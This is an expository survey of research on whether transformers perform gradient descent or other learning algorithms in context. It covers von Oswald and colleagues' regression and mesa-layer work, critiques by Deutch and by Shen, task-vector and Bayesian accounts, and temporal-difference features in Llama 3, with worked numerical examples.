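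### Regression, with a gradient step as the yardstick

The regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues were also explicit meta-learning. Each training example was a complete regression problem that the network had to learn from the prompt. Each problem had ten labeled examples, with ten-dimensional inputs whose coordinates lay between −1 and 1 and labels given by a random linear rule without noise. Every problem was new, so memorizing answers could not help. The trained network was compared with a construction from the same paper, in which one layer of linear self-attention takes one gradient step, using the learning rate that worked best on average over 10,000 problems.

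The trained single-layer transformer closely matched one step of gradient descent. It reached the same loss, and its predictions implied nearly the same linear model. Because two different algorithms could agree on both measures, von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights. They corrected a difference in scale that does not affect the output, then averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones. The averaged network performed as well as either original.

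They also tested the layer outside its training conditions. On inputs larger than any in training, where a fixed learning rate overshoots, the layer's error grew as fast as that of gradient descent. There is no particular reason to expect this failure from a network that fitted the line in some other way. They then applied the layer repeatedly, which training had never required. With a damping factor of 0.75, its loss kept falling in step with that of repeated gradient descent.

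Two people with access to these weights would probably agree about what the layer computes. Few results in this area are as clear, and it helps that the network has only one layer and no softmax.

Deeper networks did better than one ordinary gradient step per layer, so plain gradient descent does not describe them. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a variant they named GD++ does. Each step of GD++ corrects the labels and also multiplies the inputs by I − γXXᵀ, where the columns of X are the inputs and γ is one extra parameter to tune.

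This helps because ordinary gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, since the same learning rate applies to all of them. Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another. The best learning rate is 0.4, and one step leaves errors 60% as large as before in both directions. With γ = 0.1, the transformation shrinks the inputs more in the steep direction than in the shallow one, and the curvatures become 0.81 and 1.44. The best learning rate is now about 0.89, and the next step leaves errors 28% as large.

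GD++ almost perfectly matched a network that applies the same layer twice, including on larger inputs than those in training. It closely matched a network with five separate layers only when it had a separate learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in total. Averaging the trained and constructed weights in the five-layer case increased the loss, so the evidence there concerns the network's behavior and not its weights. The hypothesis had also loosened, from transformers running gradient descent to transformers running some iterative method of the same family, with settings learned in training.

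Von Oswald and colleagues then restored some components they had removed from the standard transformer. With softmax attention and layer normalization (a rescaling of activations between layers), the networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely and only after slight changes to the architecture. Adding a position-wise network before the attention layer let the model fit sine waves. Its results were very similar to those of an ordinary network after one gradient step on its last layer.

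When inputs and labels arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network took about ten times as long to train and matched one gradient step, not two. The first layer seems to have learned to merge inputs with their labels instead, because its output at each position became strongly sensitive to the neighboring token shortly before the loss dropped. This only worked with softmax in the first layer. Von Oswald and colleagues expected the gradient-descent account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning in larger models.

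### Next-token prediction on simulated systems

All of these networks had been trained directly on the task of learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues tested whether a network trained only to predict the next element of a sequence develops an optimizer on its own.

The training data came from simulated dynamical systems instead of text. A system has a state, which is a list of numbers, and each step multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a little random noise. The matrix is random and orthogonal, so it rotates or reflects the state without stretching it. In the simplest version, the transformer sees the whole state at each step. In a second version it sees only a lower-dimensional projection of the state, and in a third the state passes through a small nonlinear network before the matrix acts on it. Every sequence has its own matrix,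 so to predict well the transformer has to estimate the matrix from the sequence so far. For the simplest systems, the best way to do this is least squares.

#### Binding neighboring tokens

The construction needs each token to contain both an element and its predecessor, but raw sequences do not come in that form, so a trained network that uses such an algorithm should build these combined tokens first. Tests on a trained seven-layer softmax transformer supported this. A linear probe could read the previous element almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but elements further back were much harder to recover. The first layer also attended almost entirely to the current and previous positions, whatever the data contained.

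The version with hidden state gave a sharper test because predicting the next observation takes several consecutive partial observations, not just one. According to the theory, the network should combine enough observations for their total dimension to at least equal that of the hidden state. If the state has 15 dimensions and the network sees 5 at a time, it needs three observations. On these tasks the probes recovered elements from further back, about four steps. On the nonlinear tasks, early layers came to represent the transformed state that the system uses internally, which makes the rest of the problem linear.

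Finding this binding step does not favor gradient descent over the induction head, because both explanations include it and differ only in what the later layers do.

#### One layer and six layers of linear attention

To study those later layers on their own, von Oswald and colleagues trained linear-attention networks on tokens that already contained both elements. A single trained layer implemented the one-step construction almost exactly. Its weight matrices showed the same pattern, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with a learned learning rate and starting point. The matrices also contained faint additional structure, which the researchers traced to a slightly modified inner objective. Training had determined the objective as well as the step, making it a "mesa-objective" in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, though on a very small scale.

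Six-layer networks were highly regular. In each head, two matrix products containing 3,200 numbers determine the output. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced these with 16 numbers, the averages along the diagonal of each block of the matrices, and the loss barely changed. It also barely changed when they used weights halfway between the trained and compressed ones.

The 16-number formula was short, but they called it convoluted and found it difficult to connect to their own theory, in which each layer brings the query a little closer to the form that lets a single gradient step complete the computation. They instead tested whether one set of probes could read the next element of the sequence from each layer, and whether another could read the preconditioned query, which a network has no obvious reason to compute unless it is running this type of algorithm. Both sets were more successful at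 deeper layers and with longer contexts.

The six-layer network's error also followed that of six steps of the theoretical algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the algorithm's settings for the lowest error, not for resemblance to the transformer, so the match didn't come from fitting the algorithm to the network. But a network using a different method could have similar error, because least squares is the best solution to this task and any good six-layer method has to approach its error curve from above. The preconditioning probes are better evidence because they test for an intermediate quantity, although they show only that it is present.

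#### Standard transformers

Full transformers, with softmax and position-wise networks, gave similar results on all three kinds of system. Transformers with three and seven layers had almost the same error as three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, and the same two kinds of probe succeeded. For the harder systems, the algorithm needed to start from the right features, such as several observations joined together, which von Oswald and colleagues supplied by hand in the comparison.

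The theory depends on linear attention, which standard transformers do not have, so the researchers tested how much the softmax matters. They replaced one softmax layer of a trained transformer with a linear layer trained to imitate it, and measured how much performance fell. When the data had many dimensions, replacing any layer after the first made little difference. Replacing the first layer hurt performance a lot, as expected, since that layer has to pick out one particular neighbor. Because this test intervenes on the network, it is stronger evidence than a probe.

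An induction head needs a strongly nonlinear softmax to single out the best match, and these later layers did not use one. Von Oswald and colleagues found, as theory predicts, that the error of induction-head copying rose with the dimension even at the best sharpness setting, while the error of least squares hardly changed. In low dimensions the linear replacement fitted less well, so the evidence against copying is weaker there.

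#### Using the same network for regression

To look for the kind of in-context learning seen in GPT-3, von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformer regression problems as sequences of alternating inputs and labels. The transformer's training data had contained no regression problems, but its error fell as the number of examples in the sequence grew.

The network did not reach the best possible error because its first layer joins every element to the one before it, and so also pairs each label with the next, unrelated input. In the earlier worked example, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3 form the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. A network that joins neighbors gets the four training pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). Least squares then gives a weight of 26/25, or 1.04, and a prediction of about 3.1, where the right answer is 6. With random high-dimensional data, the false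 pairs cause less error because they point in no consistent direction.

The network's error rose briefly before it fell, and researchers have reported the same "early ascent" in large language models. Ordinary least squares on the same contaminated pairs produced a similar curve, including the initial rise. A general tendency to give good answers would not produce such a detailed match in how the two systems fail. Tuning a single separator token, placed after each pair, reduced the error considerably, and a tuned token at the start of the sequence helped further with the first few examples.

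Von Oswald and colleagues described their results as a concrete toy model in which mesa-optimization occurs, and added that it still needed to be studied outside controlled settings.

### From the mesa-layer to MesaNet

Von Oswald and colleagues also used the simulated systems for a first test of the mesa-layer. A network with one softmax layer to bind neighbors and one mesa-layer to solve the regression outperformed the seven-layer transformer and every other network they tested. They counted this as support for the hypothesis, but the support is weak, because an exact least-squares solver should do well on a task whose answer is least squares, whatever ordinary transformers compute. The result is more relevant to whether the concept is useful to designers, though the real test of that is performance on language.

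von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, first had to make the layer practical. The original version could not process positions in parallel, and at 400 million parameters it was already ten times slower than the new one. It also became numerically unstable when it was allowed to forget old tokens, and without forgetting its perplexity was about 23% worse. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) The new layer keeps two running matrices, one summarizing how keys go with values and the other how keys overlap with each other. For each query it then solves a system of linear equations with conjugate gradient, a standard iterative method.

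The layer belongs to a family of recurrent alternatives to softmax attention. These need only constant memory, whereas a transformer's memory grows with the length of the text. Von Oswald and colleagues show that each member of the family learns a small linear model from the tokens it has read, and that the members differ in the loss they use and in how hard they work on it. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.1 and no forgetting, the results are:

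| Layer | What it does with each new pair | Fitted weight | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | Adds value times key | 1.0 | 3 |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step on the newest pair's squared error | 0.92 | 2.76 |
| Mesa-layer | Solves least squares over all pairs so far | 2 | 6 |

(The mesa-layer always includes a small penalty on large weights, which the table leaves out.)

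The researchers trained language models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, changing only this one layer between models. MesaNet had the lowest or nearly the lowest perplexity of the recurrent designs on most of the test sets and on average matched a standard transformer. The differences were small. On a set of government reports, for example, MesaNet scored 9.80, Gated DeltaNet (a DeltaNet that can forget) 9.88 and the transformer 9.69. The recurrent models predicted better than the transformer near the beginning of a text and worse further on, and MesaNet stayed ahead of the transformer for longer than most, to beyond 512 tokens.

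The gaps between models were larger on tasks that depend on using the context. The table gives scores for the billion-parameter models, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Reasoning that needs long context | Recalling facts from the prompt | Unscrambling words, 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated linear attention | 44.34 | 39.64 | 7.29 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.84 | 39.54 | 8.90 |
| MesaNet | 45.03 | 41.79 | 10.10 |
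| Transformer | 45.54 | 52.27 | 6.98 |

MesaNet did best of these models at unscrambling words, which a model has to learn from the examples. It did worse than the transformer at translation from examples and much worse at recall. A fixed-size summary of the text cannot store every detail, however well the layer fits it. Von Oswald and colleagues also tested, as a control, transformers that could see only the last few tokens. A window of four tokens was enough for competitive scores on many popular reasoning benchmarks, so they reported those benchmarks separately from the tasks in the table.

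The main drawback of the mesa-layer is the amount of computation. With k solver steps, it needs roughly k times as many arithmetic operations as gated linear attention, and the standard setting was 30 steps. Letting the solver stop when its answer was accurate enough cut the average to about nine steps with no loss of quality. Only one or two heads in each layer needed more steps as the text grew longer.

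This is perhaps the clearest case of the hypothesis leading to something engineers could use. Although the solver is built in, the researchers connect their work to mesa-optimization because the objectives that the layers solve at run time are learned in training. Training sets the keys and values that define each head's regression problem, and these vary widely from head to head. In discussing built-in search, Hubinger and colleagues were less concerned with cases like this one, where the search is visible and its objective is learned.

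### Other accounts of the same networks

Several researchers have described small in-context learners in terms other than gradient descent, and some of these descriptions conflict with the gradient descent account much more than others.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers trained on linear regression learn higher-order optimization methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In the example with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the slope at a weight of zero is −10 and the curvature is 5. Newton's method, the classic second-order method, subtracts the slope divided by the curvature from the weight and reaches the exact answer, 2, in one step. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 1.

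Von Oswald and colleagues had already found that deep networks beat plain gradient descent, and both GD++ and preconditioning correct for curvature. If Fu and colleagues are right, the networks still minimize the same loss by an iterative method, so the mesa-objective is unchanged and the two groups disagree only about what to call the algorithm.

Bayesian accounts are harder to separate from optimization. If the weight in the example comes from a standard normal distribution and the labels contain noise with variance 1, the most probable weight given the two pairs is about 1.67, the same as the ridge-regression answer with a penalty of 1. von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence and describe their trained transformers as performing Bayesian inference under the correct assumptions about the data. A Bayesian account specifies what a good learner should output, while an optimization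 account proposes how the network computes it, so both can be true of the same network. Outputs alone therefore cannot show whether the network computes them by optimization.

A more serious challenge is that the algorithm changes with the training data. In one experiment by von Oswald and colleagues, every sequence used the same matrix and only the starting state varied. The network learned the matrix during training, so it had no need to infer anything from the context, and they found no evidence of the mesa-optimizers described in their theory. A single layer did far better than a gradient step, the weights had less structure, and the probes for preconditioned queries barely improved with depth.

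That result fits the argument that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, and their toy formula, that diverse tasks favor run-time optimization, though the researchers presented the result as a prediction of their own theory.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied training data that falls between a single rule and an endless supply of new ones. The data came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. For many values of K, they fixed a set of K chains and trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated only from that set.

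A network can predict such sequences by counting what has occurred so far, which works for any chain, including new ones. It can also use the sequence to identify which of the K training chains produced it and apply that chain's probabilities, which takes less evidence but fails on a chain outside the set. Each approach has a crude form that uses how often single states occur and a better one that uses pairs of neighboring states. Gibson and colleagues found networks using all four strategies, depending on K and the length of training.

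When trained on few chains, the networks learned to recognize and recall them. Above a certain number of chains, they switched abruptly to counting pairs. Between this threshold and a higher one, further training made the networks go back to memorizing and lose the ability to handle new chains. Above the higher threshold, they appeared to keep generalizing indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between two developing circuits, and the higher one to a limit on how many chains the network can store.

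To identify the circuits, they replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average value and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks restricted to the resulting circuits, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance. The counting strategy used an induction head. The recalling strategy used an unfamiliar circuit that pools information from the whole sequence into a representation of the chain, which later layers use to make the prediction. In the terms used here, this second strategy is closer to amortized optimization than to search, because the network applies a learned mapping from the evidence to the answer.

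The 2019 formula does less well here than in the simple comparison. As it predicts, greater diversity pushed the networks toward a general method. But in the formula, longer training either has no effect on the switch or favors run-time optimization, depending on how hard search is to build. Between the two thresholds, longer training instead moved the networks from the general method toward memorization. The comparison is loose, since counting transitions is not search in the 2019 sense and the formula does not account for a network that can generalize first and memorize later.

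Gibson and colleagues' finding does not directly contradict that of von Oswald and colleagues, because least-squares fitting and an ideal induction head give the same answer on Markov chains. If each state is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, using least squares to fit a matrix that predicts the next vector from the current one gives exactly the observed transition frequencies. For example, if state A has led to B twice and to A once, least squares predicts B with a weight of two thirds, and so does an ideal induction head, which averages whatever followed A. Testing a network's predictions on such data therefore cannot show which mechanism it uses. The simulated dynamical systems can distinguish the two because their states are almost never identical, and in many dimensions what followed even the closest earlier state is a poor predictor of what comes next.

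Text tokens are discrete, and the same word often recurs exactly, but a transformer turns each token into a long vector and mixes in its context before the later layers compare anything.

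## Pretrained language models: does in-context learning behave like gradient descent?

Most of the networks in those experiments were small, and researchers knew the best possible answers to the tasks. Language models such as GPT-3 are larger and learn from ordinary text rather than regression problems, and nobody can write down the ideal next-word predictor. Researchers therefore compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent on a trained model's weights with a few new examples. They put examples in a model's prompt, fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same examples, and measured how similar the results were.

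### The claim that GPT fine-tunes itself

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning. Its argument starts from an identity that Irie and colleagues had revived earlier that year. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, the change in the layer's output has the form of linear attention, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues uses the same rearrangement to turn a gradient step into an attention layer.

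Dai and colleagues applied this identity in reverse. Without the softmax, an attention head's output at the end of a prompt splits into one part from the question and one from the examples. They treat the first part as the initial weights of a linear layer and the second as an update to those weights. The value vectors of the example tokens, which they call meta-gradients, take the place of the error signals.

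When the identity is used in reverse, to read a linear attention head's output as a weight update, it does not guarantee that the update reduces the loss. In the earlier toy problem, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the keys are 1 and 2. If a head produced the values 5 and −3, the update would be 5×1 − 3×2 = −1. Moving the weight from 0 to −1 raises the squared-error loss from 10 to 22.5, but the identity still holds. Because it holds for every linear attention head, trained or not, it is not evidence about GPT. The implicit weight updates of Dherin and colleagues have the same weakness. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues avoids it by specifying that the values are errors on the examples.

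The evidence about GPT therefore has to come from the measurements. Dai and colleagues tested two GPT-style models from Facebook's fairseq library, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights, on six text-classification tasks. Each prompt contained at most 32 examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on the same examples in the same order, taking one step per example and changing only the matrices that produce keys and values. These restrictions make the comparison fairer, but they also create some of the resemblance. Dai and colleagues list the examples, their order and the focus on attention as properties that the two procedures share, and all three follow from how they set up the fine-tuning.

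The accuracy of the smaller model, in percent, was:

| Task | No examples | Fine-tuned | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels (SST2) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST5) | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 |
| Movie reviews (MR) | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 |
| News topic (AGNews) | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (CB) | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 |

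Examples in the prompt raised accuracy on SST2 by 22 points, while fine-tuning raised it by 3. That difference is surprisingly large if in-context learning is a hidden form of the same fine-tuning.

Dai and colleagues relied on other measures. One was the share of questions that in-context learning got right, among those the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning. This share was 86% for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. A low share would have counted against the claim, but a high one is little evidence about mechanism. The measure ignores questions that only in-context learning got right, so a perfect classifier would score 100% however it worked.

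At each layer, Dai and colleagues measured how the examples and fine-tuning each changed the attention output at the last token. The cosine similarity of the two changes, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.186 for the smaller model and 0.225 for the larger. It was about zero when they replaced the fine-tuning change with a random one. They also found that fine-tuning made the model's attention to the words of the question more like its attention during in-context learning (the similarity rose from 0.338 to 0.442 in the smaller model). The two procedures ranked the example tokens in somewhat similar orders, with rank correlations of about 0.2.

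Scores near zero would have counted against the implicit fine-tuning account, but the tests were easy to pass. Two changes that both push a model toward the right answers may well point in partly similar directions whatever produced them, while random changes do not push it toward the right answers. A stricter baseline would have been a procedure that improves the answers without gradient descent.

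Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to modify attention. Gradient descent with momentum adds a running average of past gradients to each step, so they added a running average of past value vectors to attention. In models with 350 million weights, perplexity on the longest validation texts fell from 15.14 to 15.02, and average accuracy on six in-context tasks rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. They took these gains as further support for the analogy. However, a running average also makes attention favor recent tokens, and they note that earlier researchers had already found this helpful in language models. The gains therefore do not depend on the analogy being right.

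### An untrained network as a control

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) distinguish two claims about gradient descent. In the regression studies, the gradient is that of a small, usually linear model of the examples and has a simple formula, whereas in Dai and colleagues' account it is that of the language model itself and is extremely complicated. Deutch and colleagues call the second claim the strong correspondence, and it is the one they criticize.

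Deutch and colleagues found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues measured changes in attention output, which was to rescale each output to length 1 before subtracting. Suppose that the output without examples is a vector z of length 1, that in-context learning adds a random vector r to it, and that fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector r′, each with a squared length of 3. The similarity between r and r′ should be 0. However, both new outputs have length 2, so after rescaling the changes become (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Because both now contain −z, their similarity is 0.25. Unrelated random changes can therefore score higher than either average that Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues removed the rescaling, the average for the 1.3-billion-weight model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

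Deutch and colleagues then ran the same comparison on a network with random weights. Models acquire in-context learning during training, so any similarity found in an untrained network cannot come from a learned optimizer. They cite Hubinger and colleagues when explaining that this control rules out "a learned form of mesa-optimization" as the cause. They also changed the attention measure to compare changes in attention instead of the attention scores themselves.

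| Task | Change in output, trained | Change in output, untrained | Change in attention, trained | Change in attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subj | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On the output measure, the untrained network did at least as well as the trained one on four of the five tasks. Deutch and colleagues' summary, that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones, is too broad, because on the attention measure the trained model is well ahead on SST5 and somewhat ahead on SST2 and Subj. Dai and colleagues' reading would have been much more credible if the random network had scored zero everywhere, which could easily have happened. Since the random network did so well on the output measure, similarity in the outputs can't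 count as evidence for a learned optimizer.

There is also a structural reason to doubt the strong correspondence. During in-context learning, a layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to each layer depends on gradients from the layers above, which a forward pass would have to estimate.

Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning without this problem, called layer-causal gradient descent. It converts each layer's output directly into a prediction of the next token, as if the network ended there, and uses the loss of that prediction to update only that layer. Averaged over the six tasks, similarity to in-context learning rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention, although both fell on AGNews. The scores are still low, and Deutch and colleagues describe the results as mixed. They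 could not rule out that the improvement came from something incidental, such as the method's larger updates. They tested only one model, and their measures assume that every layer does its own gradient descent. A network that optimized in only a few layers, or on a small internal model, could score low on all of these comparisons.

### Fine-tuning and in-context learning in LLaMA-7B

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) similarly distinguished what a transformer can express from what models learn from natural text. They argued that the constructions and regression experiments support only claims about what a transformer can express, because the networks involved either had hand-written weights or were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on.

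They also compared the weights that von Oswald and colleagues built by hand with those of LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. In a model that size, the construction would need key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, and LLaMA-7B's are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a network that stored its vectors in rotated coordinates could perform the same computation with dense matrices, and training has no particular reason to line the vectors up with the axes. Their objection about the learning rate is harder to answer. The construction divides the rate by the number of examples, so it needs different weights for prompts with four and eight examples, but a trained model has only one set.

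They also argue that in-context learning cannot be gradient descent because the two respond differently to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole batch averages over all the examples, so shuffling them changes nothing, but language models are known to give different answers when the examples in a prompt are reordered. Shen and colleagues confirmed the difference on LLaMA-7B by presenting eight AGNews examples in ten different orders.

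In-context learning's sensitivity to the order of examples rules out an exact match with whole-batch gradient descent, the simplest internal optimizer, but is compatible with some others. Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on one example at a time, which makes the result depend on order. Shen and colleagues also tested variants of gradient descent in which order matters, and found in-context learning much more sensitive to it than those variants. However, a stack of masked attention layers, like the one von Oswald and colleagues analyzed for sequences, would also respond to order, because each position works only with the examples before it.

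In their main experiment, Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples from four classification datasets and compared this with fine-tuning for up to 200 passes over the same examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or only the value matrix of a single layer, either a deep one or a middle one, where they guessed an internal model might be. They measured each method's accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two methods shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. In-context learning differed from every kind of fine-tuning on all three measures. Its results with the examples in different orders were much closer to each other than to those of fine-tuning.

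A close match would have been strong evidence for implicit fine-tuning. The mismatch is harder to interpret, because Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other. Apart from very early checkpoints, most pairs that differed in learning rate and training length shared few of their top tokens. A poor match between in-context learning and gradient descent is therefore weaker evidence against their equivalence than it seems. Shen and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not search every possible subset of weights for an internal model. They concluded that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis, and conceded that the universal version they had tested, covering any model and any task, may be too strong.

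Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on eight AGNews examples gave 42% accuracy, and that it took 512 examples to reach 69%. On SST-2, the same numbers of examples gave 49% and 75%. In-context learning reached comparable accuracy with far fewer examples. They suggest that instead of doing something like gradient descent, the model may use the examples to recognize the task and then rely on what it already knows.

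### Recognizing the task

Suppose a prompt pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then gives Germany. A procedure that learned only from those two pairs could not produce Berlin. The model's weights must already contain that fact, and the examples only indicate that the question is about capitals and not, say, currencies. In the regression experiments, by contrast, the prompt contains everything needed to find the answer. The model could still be using gradient descent in the Germany case, since a small internal model built on features such as "capital of" could learn from two examples which feature to use, but most of the learning would have happened during training.

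Some evidence suggests that the examples in a prompt often do little more than indicate the task. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) studies small transformers on regression problems, but it also reviews earlier findings from language models. In classification and multiple-choice tasks, replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often lowers accuracy only modestly. A learner that fitted the examples would also fit the wrong labels, and its accuracy should fall sharply. The result is therefore evidence against any account, including gradient descent, in which the model learns these tasks mainly from the labels.

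Hendel, Geva and Globerson's *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) argues that a model often recognizes a task by compressing the examples into a single vector, which it then uses to steer its answer. To test such a claim, a researcher runs the model on a prompt with examples, copies out an internal vector, and inserts it while the model processes a new question without examples. For the test to succeed, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) requires the model with the inserted vector to do better than it does without examples and nearly as well as it does with them. The model does not see the new question when the researcher extracts the vector, so the vector can contain information about the task but not about the answer.

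This test would have failed if the model had to compare each new question with every example, as an induction head does, because no single vector computed in advance could replace those comparisons. Success makes pure copying less plausible for those tasks, but it does not rule out optimization. Gradient descent on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) also compresses the examples into one quantity, the weight, which then works for any question. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how task vectors emerge and function as still poorly understood, but conjectures that the task vector is a linear combination of the examples. A single gradient step from zero also produces a sum with one term per example.

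*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) gives clearer evidence for recall. Its experiments add a vector for a task to a model's internal state at different layers and measure how the answers change. The effect is strongest in the largest models and falls to nearly zero at late layers, as expected if the remaining layers have to carry out the task that the vector selects. The paper concludes that the vectors are references to functions, not simple shifts in meaning from one word to another. Such a reference selects a procedure the network already has, much as Gibson and colleagues' small networks recognized a Markov chain from training and recalled its probabilities. According to Rød and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt later compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads in several language models, and found that in-context learning in the larger ones depends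 mainly on the function-vector heads.

If this is right, in-context learning on familiar tasks is closer to amortized optimization than to mesa-optimization, because the search happened during training and the forward pass retrieves the result.

### Bayesian inference over tasks

Xie and colleagues had already given a more formal account of recognition, in which a language model infers the task, a hidden variable, from the prompt by updating its probabilities over the tasks from its training, as a Bayes-optimal agent would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this account from toy domains to large language models in practical settings.

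In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested language models with biased coins. The models often started with a wrong expectation about the coin, but as flips accumulated in the prompt, they updated their predictions broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining error came from the starting expectation rather than the updating. For example, a model that behaves as if it had already seen seven heads and three tails will predict heads with probability 0.7. Suppose the coin actually lands heads a quarter of the time. After 20 flips with five heads, correct updating gives 12/30, or 0.4, which is still well above 0.25. After 200 flips with 50 heads, it gives 57/210, or 0.27. Evidence in the prompt also outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias.

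If the models had ignored the flips or overreacted to them, that would have been evidence against both the Bayesian account and a competent internal optimizer. So, as with the regression networks, the outputs alone do not show how the models compute them. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a hypothesis that combines the two accounts, in which small transformers approximate Bayesian inference by gradient descent and larger ones come closer because they can take more steps.

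*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a theoretical way to measure how close a model comes to the ideal Bayesian predictor. It separates the gap between the two from the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has. For example, three flips are too few to be sure of a coin's bias, and more flips would reduce that uncertainty but longer training would not. This decomposition also concerns only the model's predictions and doesn't identify the mechanism that produces them. *Context Collapse* (2026) still presents gradient-descent emulation as one of the theoretical perspectives on in-context learning in language models, and illustrates it with the regression studies by Akyürek, von Oswald, Ahn and their colleagues. Those studies are good evidence about regression-trained transformers, but they don't advance the question about pretrained models beyond the work of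 Shen and colleagues.

### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3

The best evidence that a pretrained model runs a recognizable learning algorithm comes from reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for one particular quantity, the temporal-difference error. An agent that uses temporal-difference learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action it computes

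δ = r + γ max Q(next state) − Q(current state and action)

where r is the reward just received and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. It then moves the old estimate a fraction of the way toward the new information. Suppose an agent turns left and receives nothing, but arrives somewhere it values at 1. If its estimate for turning left was 0 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9. An agent that cared only about immediate reward would compute an error of 0, so the two kinds of learner respond differently to the same event.

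Demircan and colleagues first had Llama play a game in which an unrewarded choice of left or right led to one of two states, where a second choice earned a reward. Llama played 100 runs of 30 rounds, choosing at random in the first seven rounds of each, and often found the best strategy. The 8-billion-weight version played at roughly chance level. A Q-learning model (one that learns Q-values from temporal-difference errors) fitted Llama's choices better than a model based only on immediate reward, and much better than one that repeated earlier actions.

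The researchers examined the model's internal vectors, each 8,192 numbers long, with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to re-express such vectors as combinations of a few active features. One feature in block 34 of the model's 80 had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error of the fitted Q-learner, and it jumped when the researchers changed the rewards or the rules partway through a game. When they set this feature to zero during play, the model performed worse and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature least correlated with the error did not make the choices look less like Q-learning.

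Another version of the test used a five-by-five grid. Llama predicted a Q-learning agent's moves better when the prompt contained the agent's true rewards than when it contained random ones, so it was not just memorizing sequences of moves. Removing four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the error, made the predictions markedly worse, while removing control features had little effect.

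In the last task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 nodes in three clusters and had to predict the next node. One can learn such a network by counting transitions, or by using temporal-difference errors to learn how often each node follows another over a longer stretch. Features in the model correlated much more strongly with the errors of the second method (0.60) than with the surprise signal of the first (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

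Removing the features had an effect, so the experiments show more than that the information was present, which is usually all a probe can show. The simpler learners also matched less well, which is the reason to speak of temporal differences. However, a control feature chosen because it has the least to do with the error may have little to do with the task at all. A better comparison would have removed features that are active in the task but track something else. A correlation of 0.58 also accounts for only about a third of the variation. Demircan and colleagues studied one model, trained separate autoencoders for each task, and did not find the circuit that computes the error, though they raise the possibility that induction heads produce it.

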